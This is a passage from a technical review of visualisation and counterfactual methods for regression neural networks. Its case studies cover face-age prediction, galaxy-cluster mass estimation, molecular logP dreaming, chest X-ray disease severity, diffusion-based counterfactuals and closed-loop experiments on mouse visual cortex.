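Unit 2 has a negative weight, so maximising it lowers the prediction. Its image shows a feature that the network associates with younger faces, and a caption such as "feature important for age" would easily mislead. Minimising the unit raises the prediction, but if it is a ReLU unit, this can add at most 15 years because its activation cannot fall below zero. The search also changes the other units, which may outweigh the effect of unit 2, so the predicted age is worth recording along with the unit's activation.

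For earlier layers, contributions are only approximate because nonlinear layers lie between the unit and the output, so they need testing. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks For Regression In Leaf Counting* (Dobrescu, Giuffrida and Tsaftaris, 2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a leaf-counting network. This method passes shares of the prediction back through the network in proportion to activation times weight. The heatmaps of the last convolutional layer highlighted its top row in every image, although the plant was elsewhere. With that row set to zero, the network still counted the leaves exactly right in 41% of images, the same share as before. With only that row kept, the count was off by almost ten leaves on average. Setting a unit to zero, or to its average, and measuring the change in the prediction is a quick test to run before visualising it.

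### What regression training does to the last hidden layer

Ranking the units in a layer is useful only if they respond to different things. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) found in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* that training can remove most of these differences. They trained networks on six datasets, covering robot control, simulated driving and age prediction from faces. As training progressed, the activations in the last hidden layer collapsed onto a space with only as many dimensions as target quantities, and lined up with the output weights. In a network that predicts one number, the activations for all training examples therefore fall close to a single line, even if the layer has hundreds of units.

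Andriopoulos and colleagues saw the collapse only when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, though a small amount was enough. They explain this with a simplified model in which the last-layer activations are optimised freely. Without a penalty, these activations can vary in any way that doesn't affect the output. A penalty makes such variation increase the loss, so the best solution has none.

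#### What collapse implies for single units

Andriopoulos and colleagues did not study visualisation, so what follows is an inference from their result. If the activations lie exactly along the output weights, then

$$h_j = \frac{w_j}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,(f-b), \qquad w_j h_j = \frac{w_j^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,(f-b).$$

Each hidden unit's activation is then proportional to the difference between the prediction and the constant term. For example, a model might have two hidden units with weights 3 and 4 and a constant of 10. For a prediction of 35, their activations are 3 and 4 and their contributions are 9 and 16. For a prediction of 60, all four numbers double. The first unit always supplies 36% of the difference from 10 and the second 64%, so ranking the units by contribution gives no information about any particular input. Maximising either unit is equivalent to maximising the output.

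The images may still differ, because the collapse applies to the training data and a search can produce inputs unlike that data. One unit may respond to a noise pattern that does not affect the other. An analyst could easily mistake such differences for separate features of the task.

One way to check whether units are distinct is to run each unit's synthesised image through the whole layer. If every image activates all units in the same proportions, the units are effectively one. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) compares units in a similar way, using their responses to the inputs that activate them most, to find unusual units in image classifiers. The paper also warns against interpreting a unit by its single strongest input. In one classifier, the output for "Siberian husky" was extremely high for photographs of several dogs pulling a sled.

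#### How far down the collapse goes

Moving to an earlier layer is the natural remedy, but the next layer down may have collapsed too. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found collapse below the last layer in several kinds of network, including a 34-layer one that predicts age from faces. Their main measure is the fraction of a layer's variance that lies outside its strongest directions, counting one direction for each target. For a single target this is

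$$1 - \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the layer's principal components and $\lambda_1$ is the largest. A value near zero indicates collapse. The analyst can compute this for each layer on held-out data and look for separate features in the last layer where it is still clearly above zero.

You can't tell from a low prediction error whether a network has collapsed. On a driving task, Rangamani and Unal saw collapse with a weight decay of 0.005 but not with 0.0005 or less, even though errors were low in both cases. On a synthetic task, a weight decay of 0.001 caused collapse but made the predictions worse.

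Researchers disagree about whether collapse is desirable. Rangamani and Unal consider it a sign that a network has learned a simple solution that generalises. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, found higher test errors in collapsed networks on five robot-control tasks. They attribute this to the activations having fewer degrees of freedom than the targets, which prevents the network from producing every combination of outputs. This explanation does not easily apply to a single target, because activations that lie along a line still have the one degree of freedom it needs. Their main experiments all have between 2 and 25 targets. They also found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and greater depth can cause collapse even with little or no weight decay. Measuring collapse is therefore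 safer than inferring it from the training settings.

### Visualising a bin instead of a value

Some networks predict a continuous quantity by classifying inputs into bins, such as ages 38 to 42. They have one output neuron per bin, so the analyst can visualise the neuron for the range of interest. The network can then predict a single number by averaging the bin midpoints $m_k$, weighted by the bin probabilities $p_k$.

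Binning can also change what the hidden units learn. In a network with a single input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, each unit has a kink, the input value at which it switches on. *Regression as Classification* (Stewart, Bach and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under a simplified version of the known biases of training, a regression network needs kinks only at the ends of the data and where the slope of the target function changes. A classifier may need a kink wherever neighbouring examples fall into different bins, which can happen even where the slope is constant.

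In their example, 250 training points traced two large triangles and two small ones. The regression solution needed kinks at only 18 of the points, while the classification solution with 50 bins used up to 230. Over 30 runs, the average error was 0.046 for regression and 0.012 for classification, on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst regression network missed the small triangles entirely. Deeper networks did not have this problem in the same task, so the result may have little relevance to large image models. It is still a good reason not to retrain a regression network with bins just to make it easier to visualise, because the images would come from a different network.

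If the network already has bins, visualising one has two advantages. Its probability is bounded, like any class probability, so the search cannot increase it without limit. A high probability for one bin also rules out inputs for which the network splits its probability between distant values. A search for an average prediction of 40, by contrast, would accept an input for which the network gives equal probability to 20 and 60.

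The main disadvantage is the suppression problem also seen in classifiers. If the search suppresses "43 to 47" to raise "38 to 42", the image may exaggerate whatever separates the two groups and leave out what they share. Maximising the bin's raw score avoids this, but other bins' scores may then rise even more, so the average prediction could be 55 for an image labelled 40.

The analyst can also apply the target-value objective to the average prediction $E = \sum_k p_k m_k$. Its gradient with respect to the bin scores $S_k$ is

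$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial S_k} = p_k\,(m_k - E).$$

Raising $E$ therefore means raising the scores of bins above the current average and lowering the scores of those below it. Using $E$ restores the order and unit of measurement that a single bin lacks. Reporting the spread of the bin probabilities alongside $E$ would reveal a probability split between 20 and 60.

### What hidden units showed in a viscosity network

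van Assen, Nishida and Fleming (2020), in *Visual perception of liquids*, visualised hidden units in a network that judges how thick a liquid is. They trained it on short computer-generated films of liquids being stirred, poured and splashed. The training labels had only sixteen values, equally spaced on a logarithmic scale from roughly water to molasses. The output is continuous, however, since a single regression neuron produces it and can predict values between the steps.

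Van Assen and colleagues started each search from the average image of the dataset plus random noise and ran it for 2,000 iterations. This starting point gave the best results of those they tried. The images for the first layer mostly showed simple motion at different speeds and orientations, and those for the second showed pulsing or flowing textures. In the third layer, the textures became so abstract that they found it hard to imagine that any single unit predicted viscosity.

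In the fourth and last hidden layer, the units produced noisy patches whose colours changed over time, in step with one another. The network's error rose by only 7% when van Assen and colleagues converted the films to greyscale, although the patches had suggested that colour sequences might matter. The synchronised colours remain unexplained. They resemble the expected result of a collapsed layer, but this layer still contained a great deal of information about the scene as well as the viscosity. The weight penalty of only $4\times10^{-9}$ and just 30 passes through the data did not favour collapse either.

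Van Assen and colleagues compared the responses of 420 units in the first three layers with 18 measures, such as contrast, motion and colour, and sorted the units into nine clusters. One cluster of 83 units, many of them in the third layer, matched none of the measures. Disabling this cluster harmed the predictions by 3.43 standard deviations more than disabling 83 random units. The images supported the findings for the early layers but did not show what this cluster responds to.

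The last hidden layer had 4,096 units, and the published figure shows 100 of them chosen at random. Some units in that layer did not respond to any of the 800 test films, so they contributed nothing to those predictions. Ranking units by contribution would have excluded them and probably given a more useful selection.

Van Assen and colleagues also retrained the network with only 15 units in this layer and got practically the same error. The narrow layer represented mainly viscosity, while the wide one also represented the scene and other details. A feature that appears in the image of a hidden unit may therefore be unnecessary for accurate prediction.

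### Directions and sparse autoencoders

Ranking single units can fail when their contributions cancel. Suppose one hidden unit responds to brightness plus wrinkles and another to brightness alone, with output weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 40. For a face with a brightness of 50 and a wrinkle score of 5, the contributions are +55 and −50. Both units seem important, and their images would show mostly brightness, yet the predicted age of 45 depends only on the wrinkles. The direction that subtracts the second unit from the first shows only the wrinkles.

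In this example the useful direction is the output itself. A larger layer has many directions to choose from, and the analyst needs a method for finding useful ones. Principal components are one option, and researchers have also fitted directions to brain responses. A third option is a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a set of features, with a penalty that keeps most features near zero for any given input.

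*SALVE* trains such an autoencoder on the last feature layer of image classifiers. Its encoder is linear, so each feature is a direction in that layer. The search maximises the feature's activation, using L2 and total-variation penalties and random transformations. For a feature associated with golf balls, the image changes from noise to circles, then to dimpled balls.

It also tests features by editing the network's output weights. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy for churches to almost zero and left accuracy for the other classes nearly unchanged. Another feature responded to towers in both churches and old petrol pumps, but suppressing it mainly reduced accuracy for petrol pumps. The image of a tower could not have shown which class relied on the feature. Retraining the autoencoder changed the exact features, but the effects of the edits were consistent.

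All of these tests were on classifiers, and applying the method to regression would require some changes. *SALVE* finds the important features for a class by averaging their activations over its images, which is impossible without classes. The contribution to the output is a natural replacement. If the autoencoder rebuilds the activations as $h \approx \sum_l z_l d_l + c$, where $z_l$ is the activation of feature $l$, $d_l$ its direction in the rebuilt layer and $c$ a constant, then feature $l$ contributes about

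$$z_l\,(w \cdot d_l)$$

to the prediction. In the example with two units, brightness has the direction $(1, 1)$ and wrinkles $(1, 0)$. With output weights of $(1, -1)$, brightness contributes 0 and wrinkles contribute 5, as they should.

The features in *SALVE* can be positive or negative, so the analyst should both maximise and minimise each one. The sign of $w \cdot d_l$ then indicates which of the two images corresponds to higher predictions.

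Reconstruction error also needs to be measured in the output's units, because an autoencoder can reproduce a layer well on average and still lose a small component that the output weights amplify. If the network predicts 61 years from the original activations and 52 from the reconstructed ones, the features fail to account for nine years of the prediction. If the layer's activations have collapsed onto a line, the autoencoder can find little beyond the prediction itself, so it is better to train it on an earlier layer.

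## Starting from a real example: galaxy clusters, molecules and medical images

A counterfactual is a real example changed as little as possible so that the model's prediction moves to a specified value. For instance, an analyst can alter a photograph of a real person just enough for the network to predict a different age, instead of synthesising a face from noise. The result is the difference between the altered photograph and the original.

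### The counterfactual objective

Let $x_0$ be the real example and $d$ a measure of distance. The search starts at $x_0$ and minimises

$$\bigl(f(x)-y^*\bigr)^2 + \lambda\, d(x, x_0).$$

The first term is the squared-error loss for a target value. The second works like the L2 penalty but pulls the input towards the real example instead of zero. Subtracting one image from the other then leaves only what the search changed. This doesn't work for an image synthesised from noise, because there is no meaningful original to subtract.

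The choice of distance matters more than one might expect. Take the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + 10$ and the seed $(2, 1)$, for which the prediction is 20, and let the target be 30. If $d$ is the squared distance, the change is

$$x^* - x_0 = \frac{y^*-f(x_0)}{25+\lambda}\,(3, 4),$$

which for $\lambda = 0.5$ is about $(1.18, 1.57)$. If $d$ is the sum of the absolute changes, the best change is $(0, 2.48)$. The absolute distance puts everything into the feature with the steepest effect, which makes the difference easy to read. But a reader could conclude from it that the model ignores $x_1$, whose effect is three quarters as large. The result also depends on the units of the features, so the analyst should first divide each by its standard deviation.

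### Why the result is local

A counterfactual describes the network near one example. The model

$$f(x) = \max(0, x_1) + 3\max(0, x_2 - 1)$$

predicts 2 for both $(2, 0)$ and $(0.5, 1.5)$. Suppose the analyst wants to raise the prediction to 3 and uses a very weak distance penalty. From $(2, 0)$, the search arrives at $(3, 0)$ and changes only the first feature. From $(0.5, 1.5)$, it arrives at $(0.6, 1.8)$ and changes mostly the second. Both answers are correct, though the two examples had the same prediction and the same target.

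As in the target sweep, the search can miss a closer solution. For a target of 4, it moves from $(2, 0)$ to $(4, 0)$, a distance of 2, although $(2.5, 1.5)$ is 1.58 away.

The obvious remedy is to use many seeds from across the output range, but their differences are hard to combine unless the examples share features that can be aligned. Faces can be aligned by their eyes, and galaxy clusters by their centres and radii.

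A search can also stay close to the example without a distance penalty by stopping after a few steps. After a single small step, the difference is the gradient at $x_0$ multiplied by the step size, which is much like a saliency map except that it keeps the sign of each change. The two studies of galaxy clusters below use this approach.

### A network that weighs galaxy clusters

A galaxy cluster consists of hundreds or thousands of galaxies held together by gravity. Astronomers use the number of clusters of each mass to test models of the universe, but most of a cluster's mass is dark matter, which they cannot see. They can observe X-rays from the hot gas between the galaxies.

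In 2018, Ntampaka and colleagues trained a network to predict a cluster's mass from an X-ray image. They took 329 massive clusters from IllustrisTNG, a large simulation of the universe, and computed what the Chandra space telescope would record for each. They viewed every cluster from three sides, then rotated and mirrored the views to produce 7,896 images of 128 by 128 pixels. Each pixel records the number of photons but not their energies. They kept all images of a cluster in the same part of the data, so no cluster appeared in both training and testing.

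The predictions scattered around the true masses by 11.6%, or by 7.7% in the best of ten training runs. A common method that uses the cluster's total brightness outside its core has a scatter of 15% to 18%. Methods that also use detailed spectra have a scatter of 5% to 7%. The network overestimated low masses and underestimated high ones, a common error near the ends of the training range.

#### Two steps towards a higher mass

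To find out which image features the network used, Ntampaka and colleagues computed the gradient of its output with respect to the image, added the gradient to the image, and then repeated the process. The network should predict higher masses for the new images.

Most of the added photons landed outside about 0.2 $R_{500c}$, and the images hardly changed inside it. The second step added photons further out than the first. $R_{500c}$ is a standard measure of a cluster's size, the radius within which the average density is 500 times the critical density of the universe.

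Clusters of the same mass can have very different cores, partly because black holes and stars release energy into the gas there, a process that is hard to model. Astronomers therefore usually exclude roughly the inner 0.15 $R_{500c}$ before estimating mass from brightness. The network apparently learned the same rule from the images and masses alone.

Ntampaka and colleagues plot the relative change in photons, $\Delta N/N$, against the distance from the centre. This measure can mislead because the core is the brightest part of a cluster, and its relative change would be small even if the search treated all pixels alike. Adding two photons to a pixel with 200 is a 1% change, but adding them to a pixel with 10 is a 20% change. The paper also includes maps of the absolute change $\Delta N$ for two clusters. In the typical one, the added photons form a rough ring between 0.15 and 1 $R_{500c}$,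 which the brightness of the core can't explain.

The pattern's outer edge is less reliable than its inner edge. The search tended to add few photons near the border of the image, which Ntampaka and colleagues suspect is an edge effect. For clusters above about $10^{13.8}$ solar masses, $R_{500c}$ lies partly outside the image.

#### Keeping the photon counts physical

Adding the gradient produces fractional and negative photon counts, which a telescope cannot record. Ntampaka and colleagues therefore set negative counts to zero and rounded the rest to whole numbers. They report that this made no significant difference to the predicted masses or the pattern.

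A search with smaller steps may never move if it rounds after every step, because any change of less than half a photon rounds back to the original count. It is safer to let the fractions accumulate and round a copy of the image when a prediction for a physical image is needed.

The rule against negative counts would matter more in a search for a lower mass, which Ntampaka and colleagues did not run. The outskirts matter most but contain few photons, so such a search would soon reduce their counts to zero.

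#### The misread core

In one cluster, unlike the others, the search added photons close to the centre and instead left a round patch above and to the right of it almost unchanged. That patch contained two very bright pixels, which the network had treated as the core. They probably came from dense, cold particles that the simulation had produced by mistake. In real observations, astronomers would remove such bright points beforehand.

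The network's design helps explain this mistake. Its three convolutional layers with pooling respond to patches about 22 pixels wide, and the next layer averages the responses over the whole image, so the network has little information about where things are. It can only recognise a core by its local appearance, and a bright spot with fainter surroundings looks like one.

This is probably the best use of the method in the study. The 11.6% scatter does not reveal such an error, and a person looking at the original image might have overlooked two bright pixels. The difference image showed the error because the unchanged patch was in the wrong place.

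#### Adding photons and removing them

Two years later, Yan, Mead and colleagues used a similar method on another simulation, BAHAMAS, in *Galaxy cluster mass estimation with deep learning and hydrodynamical simulations* (2020). They made about 8,000 images from nearly 2,000 clusters and added telescope noise, blurring and unrelated matter along the line of sight. They trained a separate network on each of four kinds of image: the mass in stars, two measures of X-ray brightness, and the Compton y parameter, which describes how the cluster's hot gas alters the background radiation from the early universe. Each network's predictions scattered by 16% to 19% for clusters in the middle of the mass range.

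For the X-ray networks, the gradient again showed little sensitivity to the centre. The insensitive region often followed the shape of the cluster instead of forming a circle. These networks did not average over the image before the final layers, so they had access to position. The result is considerably more convincing because it also appeared with a different simulation and a different network design.

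Yan and colleagues then tried the opposite test. They covered part of the image with a soft-edged mask about 10 pixels wide, recorded how far the predicted mass fell, and moved the mask across the whole image. For the X-ray networks, covering the outskirts had the greatest effect, in agreement with the gradient. For the other two kinds of image, the tests agreed less well:

| Image | Where the gradient was strong | Where masking mattered |
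|---|---|---|
| Stars | Next to the galaxies | Mainly the central galaxy |
| X-rays | Outskirts | Outskirts |
| Compton y | Outlines around the outskirts | Central region |

Yan and colleagues consider the two methods to be in general agreement, but consider masking less informative because the mask hides too much at once. The methods also measure different things. Suppose a prediction rises with the brightness of the centre up to some limit, and most clusters are above that limit. For those clusters, adding a little brightness does not change the prediction, so the gradient is zero, but removing the centre lowers the prediction a great deal. A region that a search leaves unchanged may therefore still be important to the prediction.

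They also checked the data without using a network. The X-ray signal from the inner 0.15 of the cluster's radius (here $R_{200}$, a slightly larger standard radius) correlated with the true mass at 0.58, compared with 0.94 for the signal from the ring around it. It therefore makes sense for a network trained to predict mass to rely on the ring. This kind of check takes little work and protects the analyst from explaining a pattern by physics that the training data do not contain.

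### Changing molecules one symbol at a time

Following a gradient means changing the input gradually, which is possible for an image but not for a molecule, since a molecule cannot contain 0.3 of a nitrogen atom. Shen, Krenn and colleagues (2020) found a way around this in *Deep Molecular Dreaming*. Their network has four layers of 500 units and predicts logP, the logarithm of the ratio of a substance's concentration in octanol, an oily liquid, to its concentration in water. A substance with a high logP dissolves better in oil than in water, which affects how a drug enters cells. They trained the network on 10,000 small molecules from the QM9 dataset.

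#### Making strings optimisable

The network takes in a molecule as a string of symbols in one-hot form. Each position has a list of numbers, one per possible symbol, with a 1 for the symbol present and a 0 for all others. A search on the input changes these to values other than 0 and 1. Choosing the symbol with the largest value at each position turns the result back into a molecule.

The search had difficulty converging when it started from a clean one-hot input. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of zeros and ones with other real numbers. They solved it by first replacing every 0 in the input with a random number between 0 and an upper bound, usually 0.5 to 0.9. When the upper bound was much lower, the search no longer moved the molecules towards the target.

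The noise should help because it can reduce the shift needed to change the molecule. If carbon has a 1 at some position and nitrogen a 0, the search has to shift the two by a total of more than 1 before the molecule changes. If the noise has already raised nitrogen to 0.85, a shift of just over 0.15 is enough. The noise also partly determines which symbols the search can reach, so the same molecule can change differently from run to run, and a single run is weak evidence about the network.

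#### Keeping every molecule valid

SMILES, the usual way to write molecules as strings, has grammatical rules that a search can break. For example, it marks a ring with the same digit after each of the two atoms that close it. If the search changes one of those digits into a carbon atom, the ring never closes, and the string no longer describes a molecule.

Shen and colleagues instead used SELFIES, an encoding in which every string corresponds to a valid molecule, meaning one whose atoms have permissible numbers of bonds. The analyst can therefore draw the molecule at every step of the search and follow how it changes. A valid molecule may still be unstable or impossible to make.

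#### How far the molecules moved

Shen and colleagues ran the search on all 10,000 molecules, once with a target of +3 and once with −3:

| logP | Original molecules | Target +3 | Target −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.36 | 1.52 | −0.29 |
| Lowest | −2.12 | −1.18 | −3.10 |
| Highest | 3.22 | 4.29 | 1.81 |

Both averages moved in the right direction but fell well short of their targets. On average, the molecules covered 44% of the distance to +3 and only 19% of the distance to −3. Shen and colleagues stress that a few molecules ended up outside the range of the original data. That is an achievement for a design method, but the averages are a better measure of how well the search works.

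More extreme targets made little difference. In *Inceptionism Applied to Molecular Inverse Design*, Heidenreich summarises the 2021 journal version of the study, where targets of +6 and −6 produced averages of 1.82 and −0.34.

A likely cause of the shortfall is the last step, which keeps only the largest number at each position. The network makes its prediction from the whole array, including the noise and the small changes that did not alter a symbol. The search can therefore reach a prediction of 3 for the array while the resulting molecule has a logP of 1.5. One could test this by converting the final molecule back into a clean one-hot input and running the network on it again. A large drop in the prediction would indicate that the conversion caused the shortfall, while a prediction still near 3 would mean the network is wrong about the molecule.

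#### Where the values came from

A search can push the network's own predictions to almost any value, so it matters whether the values in the table are those predictions. Shen and colleagues took the logP values for training from RDKit, a chemistry software library, but do not state explicitly how they obtained the values after the search. We can work this out from their numbers, at least for a few molecules.

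RDKit computes logP by adding up a fixed contribution for each atom, which depends on the atom's type and its neighbours. Durrant Lab's *logP*, a page of software documentation, lists these contributions. Acetylene has two carbon atoms that contribute 0.0017 each and two hydrogen atoms that contribute 0.1230 each, for a total of 0.2494. In a workshop version of their paper, Shen and colleagues give the logP of eight small molecules. Their value for acetylene is exactly 0.2494, and the other seven also match the formula to four decimal places. A trained network would hardly reproduce the formula so precisely, so these values must come from the software. The values in the table very probably do too, since their averages fall so far short of the targets.

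The search therefore changed the property that the software computes, not just the network's prediction of it. The software is independent of the network, but it uses the same formula that produced the training data. The formula also gives only an estimate. Wildman and Crippen (1999), in *Prediction of Physiochemical Parameters by Atomic Contributions*, fitted it to 9,920 molecules, with a standard deviation of 0.68 between formula and data. For a single unusual molecule, an error of that size would be as large as the average shift towards −3.

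#### Does the network link nitrogen with low logP?

When the target logP was low, the search often added nitrogen to the simplest test molecules. Shen and colleagues conclude that the network uses nitrogen as an important sign of a low logP. We can compare this conclusion with the known formula that produced the training values.

In the formula, the effect of nitrogen depends on its surroundings. Replacing the CH₃ group of propyne with an NH₂ group lowers logP from 0.64 to −0.46. But replacing one CH group of acetylene with a nitrogen atom gives hydrogen cyanide and lowers logP only from 0.25 to 0.14. The nitrogen atom contributes −1.02 in the first case and +0.02 in the second. The accurate rule is that amine groups lower logP. A few altered molecules can't show whether the network has learned this rule or a cruder one about nitrogen, but its predictions for matched pairs of amines and nitriles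 would.

Shen and colleagues also mention fluorine as a weaker sign of low logP, but the formula gives little support for this. A fluorine atom contributes +0.42 but reduces the contribution of some neighbouring carbon atoms. Replacing a hydrogen atom with fluorine lowers logP by just 0.05 in ethane and raises it by 0.30 in acetylene. If the network does treat fluorine as a sign of low logP, it has probably learned a coincidental pattern in the data.

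One of their examples also needs correcting before it can count as evidence. In it, a molecule goes from one nitrogen atom to two, then three. The text uses this to illustrate the link between nitrogen and low logP, but the caption describes a search for a higher value. Either the text or the caption is wrong, or the example contradicts the conclusion.

The link between amine nitrogen and low logP is plausible, mostly because the formula contains it. The search itself provides only a few selected examples. Counting how often each symbol appeared or disappeared across all 10,000 molecules, separately for the two targets, would have provided much stronger evidence without new experiments.

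### Deep dreaming of materials

*Inverse design of metal-organic frameworks using deep dreaming approaches* (Cleeton and Sarkisov, 2025) applies the same idea to larger structures. Metal-organic frameworks are porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal-containing nodes, and chemists want to use them to capture carbon dioxide and store energy. The usual approach is to screen large databases by computer, but most of the materials in them lack the desired properties. Cleeton and Sarkisov instead alter structures to shift their predicted properties towards the desired ones. Their network, a chemical language model with attention, handles both the prediction and the search.

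A framework must satisfy more conditions than a small molecule, because a linker that is valid by itself may not fit between the nodes. The study's *Supporting Information* (2025) therefore adds validity constraints for the linkers. It also examines structural relaxation, in which the atoms of a generated framework settle into positions of lower energy. Relaxation can change the pores, so the relaxed framework may not have the property predicted from its string.

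The word "dreaming" can mislead in this field. *System of agentic AI for the discovery of metal–organic frameworks* reports that chemists synthesised four "AI-dreamt" frameworks, using a process in which a language model proposes compositions and a diffusion model generates the crystal structures. Neither step follows the gradient of a regression network back to its input, so the synthesis does not test activation maximisation.

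A search for a working design does not need to start from a real example, but explaining a prediction requires knowing what changed and from what. *Deep neural networks for inverse design of multimode integrated gratings* concerns optical components with only three adjustable features. The search starts from random values and adjusts them until a fixed network predicts the desired optical behaviour. An engineer can then build or simulate the component, regardless of where the search started.

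### Chest X-rays and the severity of lung disease

With a medical image, we naturally want to know what the patient's scan would look like if the disease were more or less severe. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial regression training for visualizing the progression of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, tried to answer this for a disease that makes it hard to breathe out. Doctors divide the amount of air a patient can exhale in one second by the total the patient can exhale, and a ratio below 0.7 indicates the disease.

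A search on a fixed network could lower the predicted ratio with changes that look like static. To prevent this, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained two networks against each other. A generator $G$ produces a map $\Delta x$ of changes to add to the X-ray $x$, and a regression network $R$ predicts the ratio. With $y$ for the patient's true ratio and $y'$ for the desired one, the generator minimises

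$$0.3\,\bigl|R(x+\Delta x)-y'\bigr| + 0.03\,\lVert\Delta x\rVert_1,$$

while the regression network minimises

$$\bigl|R(x)-y\bigr| + 0.3\,\bigl|R(x+\Delta x)-y\bigr|.$$

The generator's objective is close to the counterfactual one, with a target and a penalty on the size of the change. The second term for $R$ is unusual because it rewards the network for predicting the original ratio even after the change. If the generator relies on static, $R$ learns to ignore it, and the size penalty then removes it from the map. The generator therefore has to find changes that $R$ cannot ignore without making wrong predictions on real X-rays.

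The regression network changes during this process, so it is not activation maximisation. The maps show how the disease alters X-rays according to a network trained for that purpose. They can't explain a network that a hospital already uses, and retraining that network this way would turn it into a different one.

The training data were 3,414 X-rays from the University of Utah Hospital, each taken within 30 days of a breathing test. For lower ratios, the generator lowered and flattened the diaphragm and darkened parts of the lungs, which are signs radiologists also look for.

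The numerical test was less convincing. For 587 pairs of X-rays, each showing the same patient without and with the disease, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared the generated map with the actual difference between the two images. The average correlation was 0.127, against 0.120 for an earlier method based on two classes. They call this significantly better, but the standard deviations over five training runs were 0.017 and 0.015, so the gap is less than one standard error. The advantage was clearer on artificial images of squares, where the right answer was known exactly (0.853 against 0.780). The X-ray correlations may be low for reasons other than a flaw in the method. The two images of each patient were taken 17 months apart on average and did not line up perfectly, and other things in the chest may have changed in between.

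Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also describe a study of heart failure by Seah and colleagues that is closer to activation maximisation. Seah and colleagues first trained a generator of chest X-rays and an encoder that turns an X-ray into a code. They then trained a small regression network to predict a value for diagnosing heart failure from the code. To explain a prediction, they kept this network fixed, adjusted the code until the value reached the diagnostic threshold, and generated the corresponding X-ray. This method can only reveal signs that the code preserves, but the predictions also depend only on those signs, since the code is the regression network's only input.

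### Diffusion models and the size of the change

In 2025, Ha and Bender returned to fixed regression networks with better image generators. Both of their methods for altering photographs use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps.

The pixel-based method changes the photograph directly. Before every prediction, it adds some noise to the altered photograph and uses the diffusion model to remove it. This also removes changes that look like static but keeps the face. When the prediction is close enough to the target, a final stage restores the areas that changed least. This happens after the last check of the prediction, so it is worth running the network once more on the finished image.

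The other method splits the photograph into a short code for the overall content and a noise map for the fine detail. The search changes only the code, and one adjustment can affect several parts of the image.

A test with artificial images measured this side effect. Each image showed a small red square on a grey background, and the network had to predict how red the square was. A perfect counterfactual would change only the square. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel-based method changed the background by 0.012 on average and the code-based method by 0.032. In one case, the code-based method moved the square slightly. The pixel-based method also came closer to the right shade of red.

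For the main experiment, Ha and Bender took an existing face classifier, gave it a single output neuron and trained only this last layer to predict age, using over 500,000 photographs. They then altered photographs of celebrities, with a target age of 80 for young people and 10 for old ones. The table compares the results with published figures for ACE, the classifier method that they adapted for the pixel-based search:

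| Measure | Pixel-based | Code-based | ACE (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still recognised as the same person | 93.1% | 80.1% | 99.6% |
| Attributes changed, out of 40 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Distance from the original set of photographs (FID) | 30.9 | 26.7 | 1.45 |

The last row explains much of the difference between regression and classification. A counterfactual for a classifier only has to cross the boundary between "young" and "old", which may take a very small change. A regression target of 80 for a 25-year-old requires a change of 55 years. Ha and Bender treat FID as a measure of realism, but a set of faces whose ages have shifted by decades should differ from the originals even if the faces are realistic. Smaller changes in age would have made the comparison fairer.

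The distance penalty was difficult to use over such a range. In the pixel-based method, it prevented the predicted age from changing, so Ha and Bender left it out. In the code-based method, a penalty on the pixels had much the same effect, while having no penalty led to aggressive changes, some of them meaningless. Penalising the sum of absolute changes to the code worked best, with a weight of only 0.00001. A slightly wider jaw alters thousands of pixels, so the change is enormous when measured in pixels, but it may need only a small change to the code. Because the distance measure determines which explanations count as small, the analyst should choose it with the expected features in mind.

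The glasses that the code-based method often added to young faces are a good example, since they alter many pixels but are a single, simple change to a person. When the image editor added glasses in a separate test, the predicted age rose by seven years on average, with a range of about five to eleven years and a larger rise for men's faces. But the editor repainted the whole area around the eyes, where wrinkles and skin texture also influence the prediction. Repainting the same area without adding glasses would have shown how much of the rise was due to the glasses.

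## Testing synthesised inputs on the system itself: models of the visual brain

Models of the visual brain allow a much stronger test of synthesised inputs than models that predict age from faces. A synthesised face belongs to nobody, so it has no true age to compare with the prediction. In models of the visual brain, a regression network predicts how strongly a neuron responds to an image. Activation maximisation then finds the image with the highest predicted response, which neuroscientists call the neuron's most exciting input. Experimenters can show that image to the same animal and record the same neuron to check the prediction.

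Neuroscientists also have a different purpose, because they use the network to learn about a neuron. A quirk such as mistaking speckle for wrinkles is a finding when the network itself is under study, but a quirk that only the network has is an error when the network stands in for a neuron. Showing the synthesised image to the animal can expose such errors.

### The closed loop in mouse visual cortex

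In 2019, neuroscientists at Baylor College of Medicine and several other institutions ran this experiment on five mice. They called the method an inception loop. They recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1), where the cortex begins to process signals from the eyes, and worked as follows:

1. Show the mouse 5,000 different grey photographs for half a second each, and record the activity of over 2,000 neurons. Show another 100 photographs ten times each to measure how consistently each neuron responds.
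2. Train a network overnight to predict the responses. All neurons share three convolutional layers, and each has its own output. The network also allows for the animal's eye position, pupil size and running.
3. Choose 150 neurons that respond reliably and that the network predicts well.
4. Synthesise an image for each neuron by gradient ascent from noise, averaging the gradient over four networks trained from different random weights.
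5. Give all the images the same average brightness and contrast.
6. On later days, show the images to the same mouse 20 times each, along with other images for comparison.

In step 2, the network minimises the Poisson loss instead of the squared error:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(\hat r_i - r_i\log \hat r_i\bigr),$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons, $r_i$ the recorded response of neuron $i$ and $\hat r_i$ the prediction. Each term is lowest when the two are equal. A small miss costs ten times less at a response of 10 than at a response of 1, which makes sense because neurons usually vary more when they respond strongly.

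Step 5 is essential for a fair comparison. Higher contrast usually produces a stronger response, so without this step the image with the most contrast could produce the strongest response regardless of its content.

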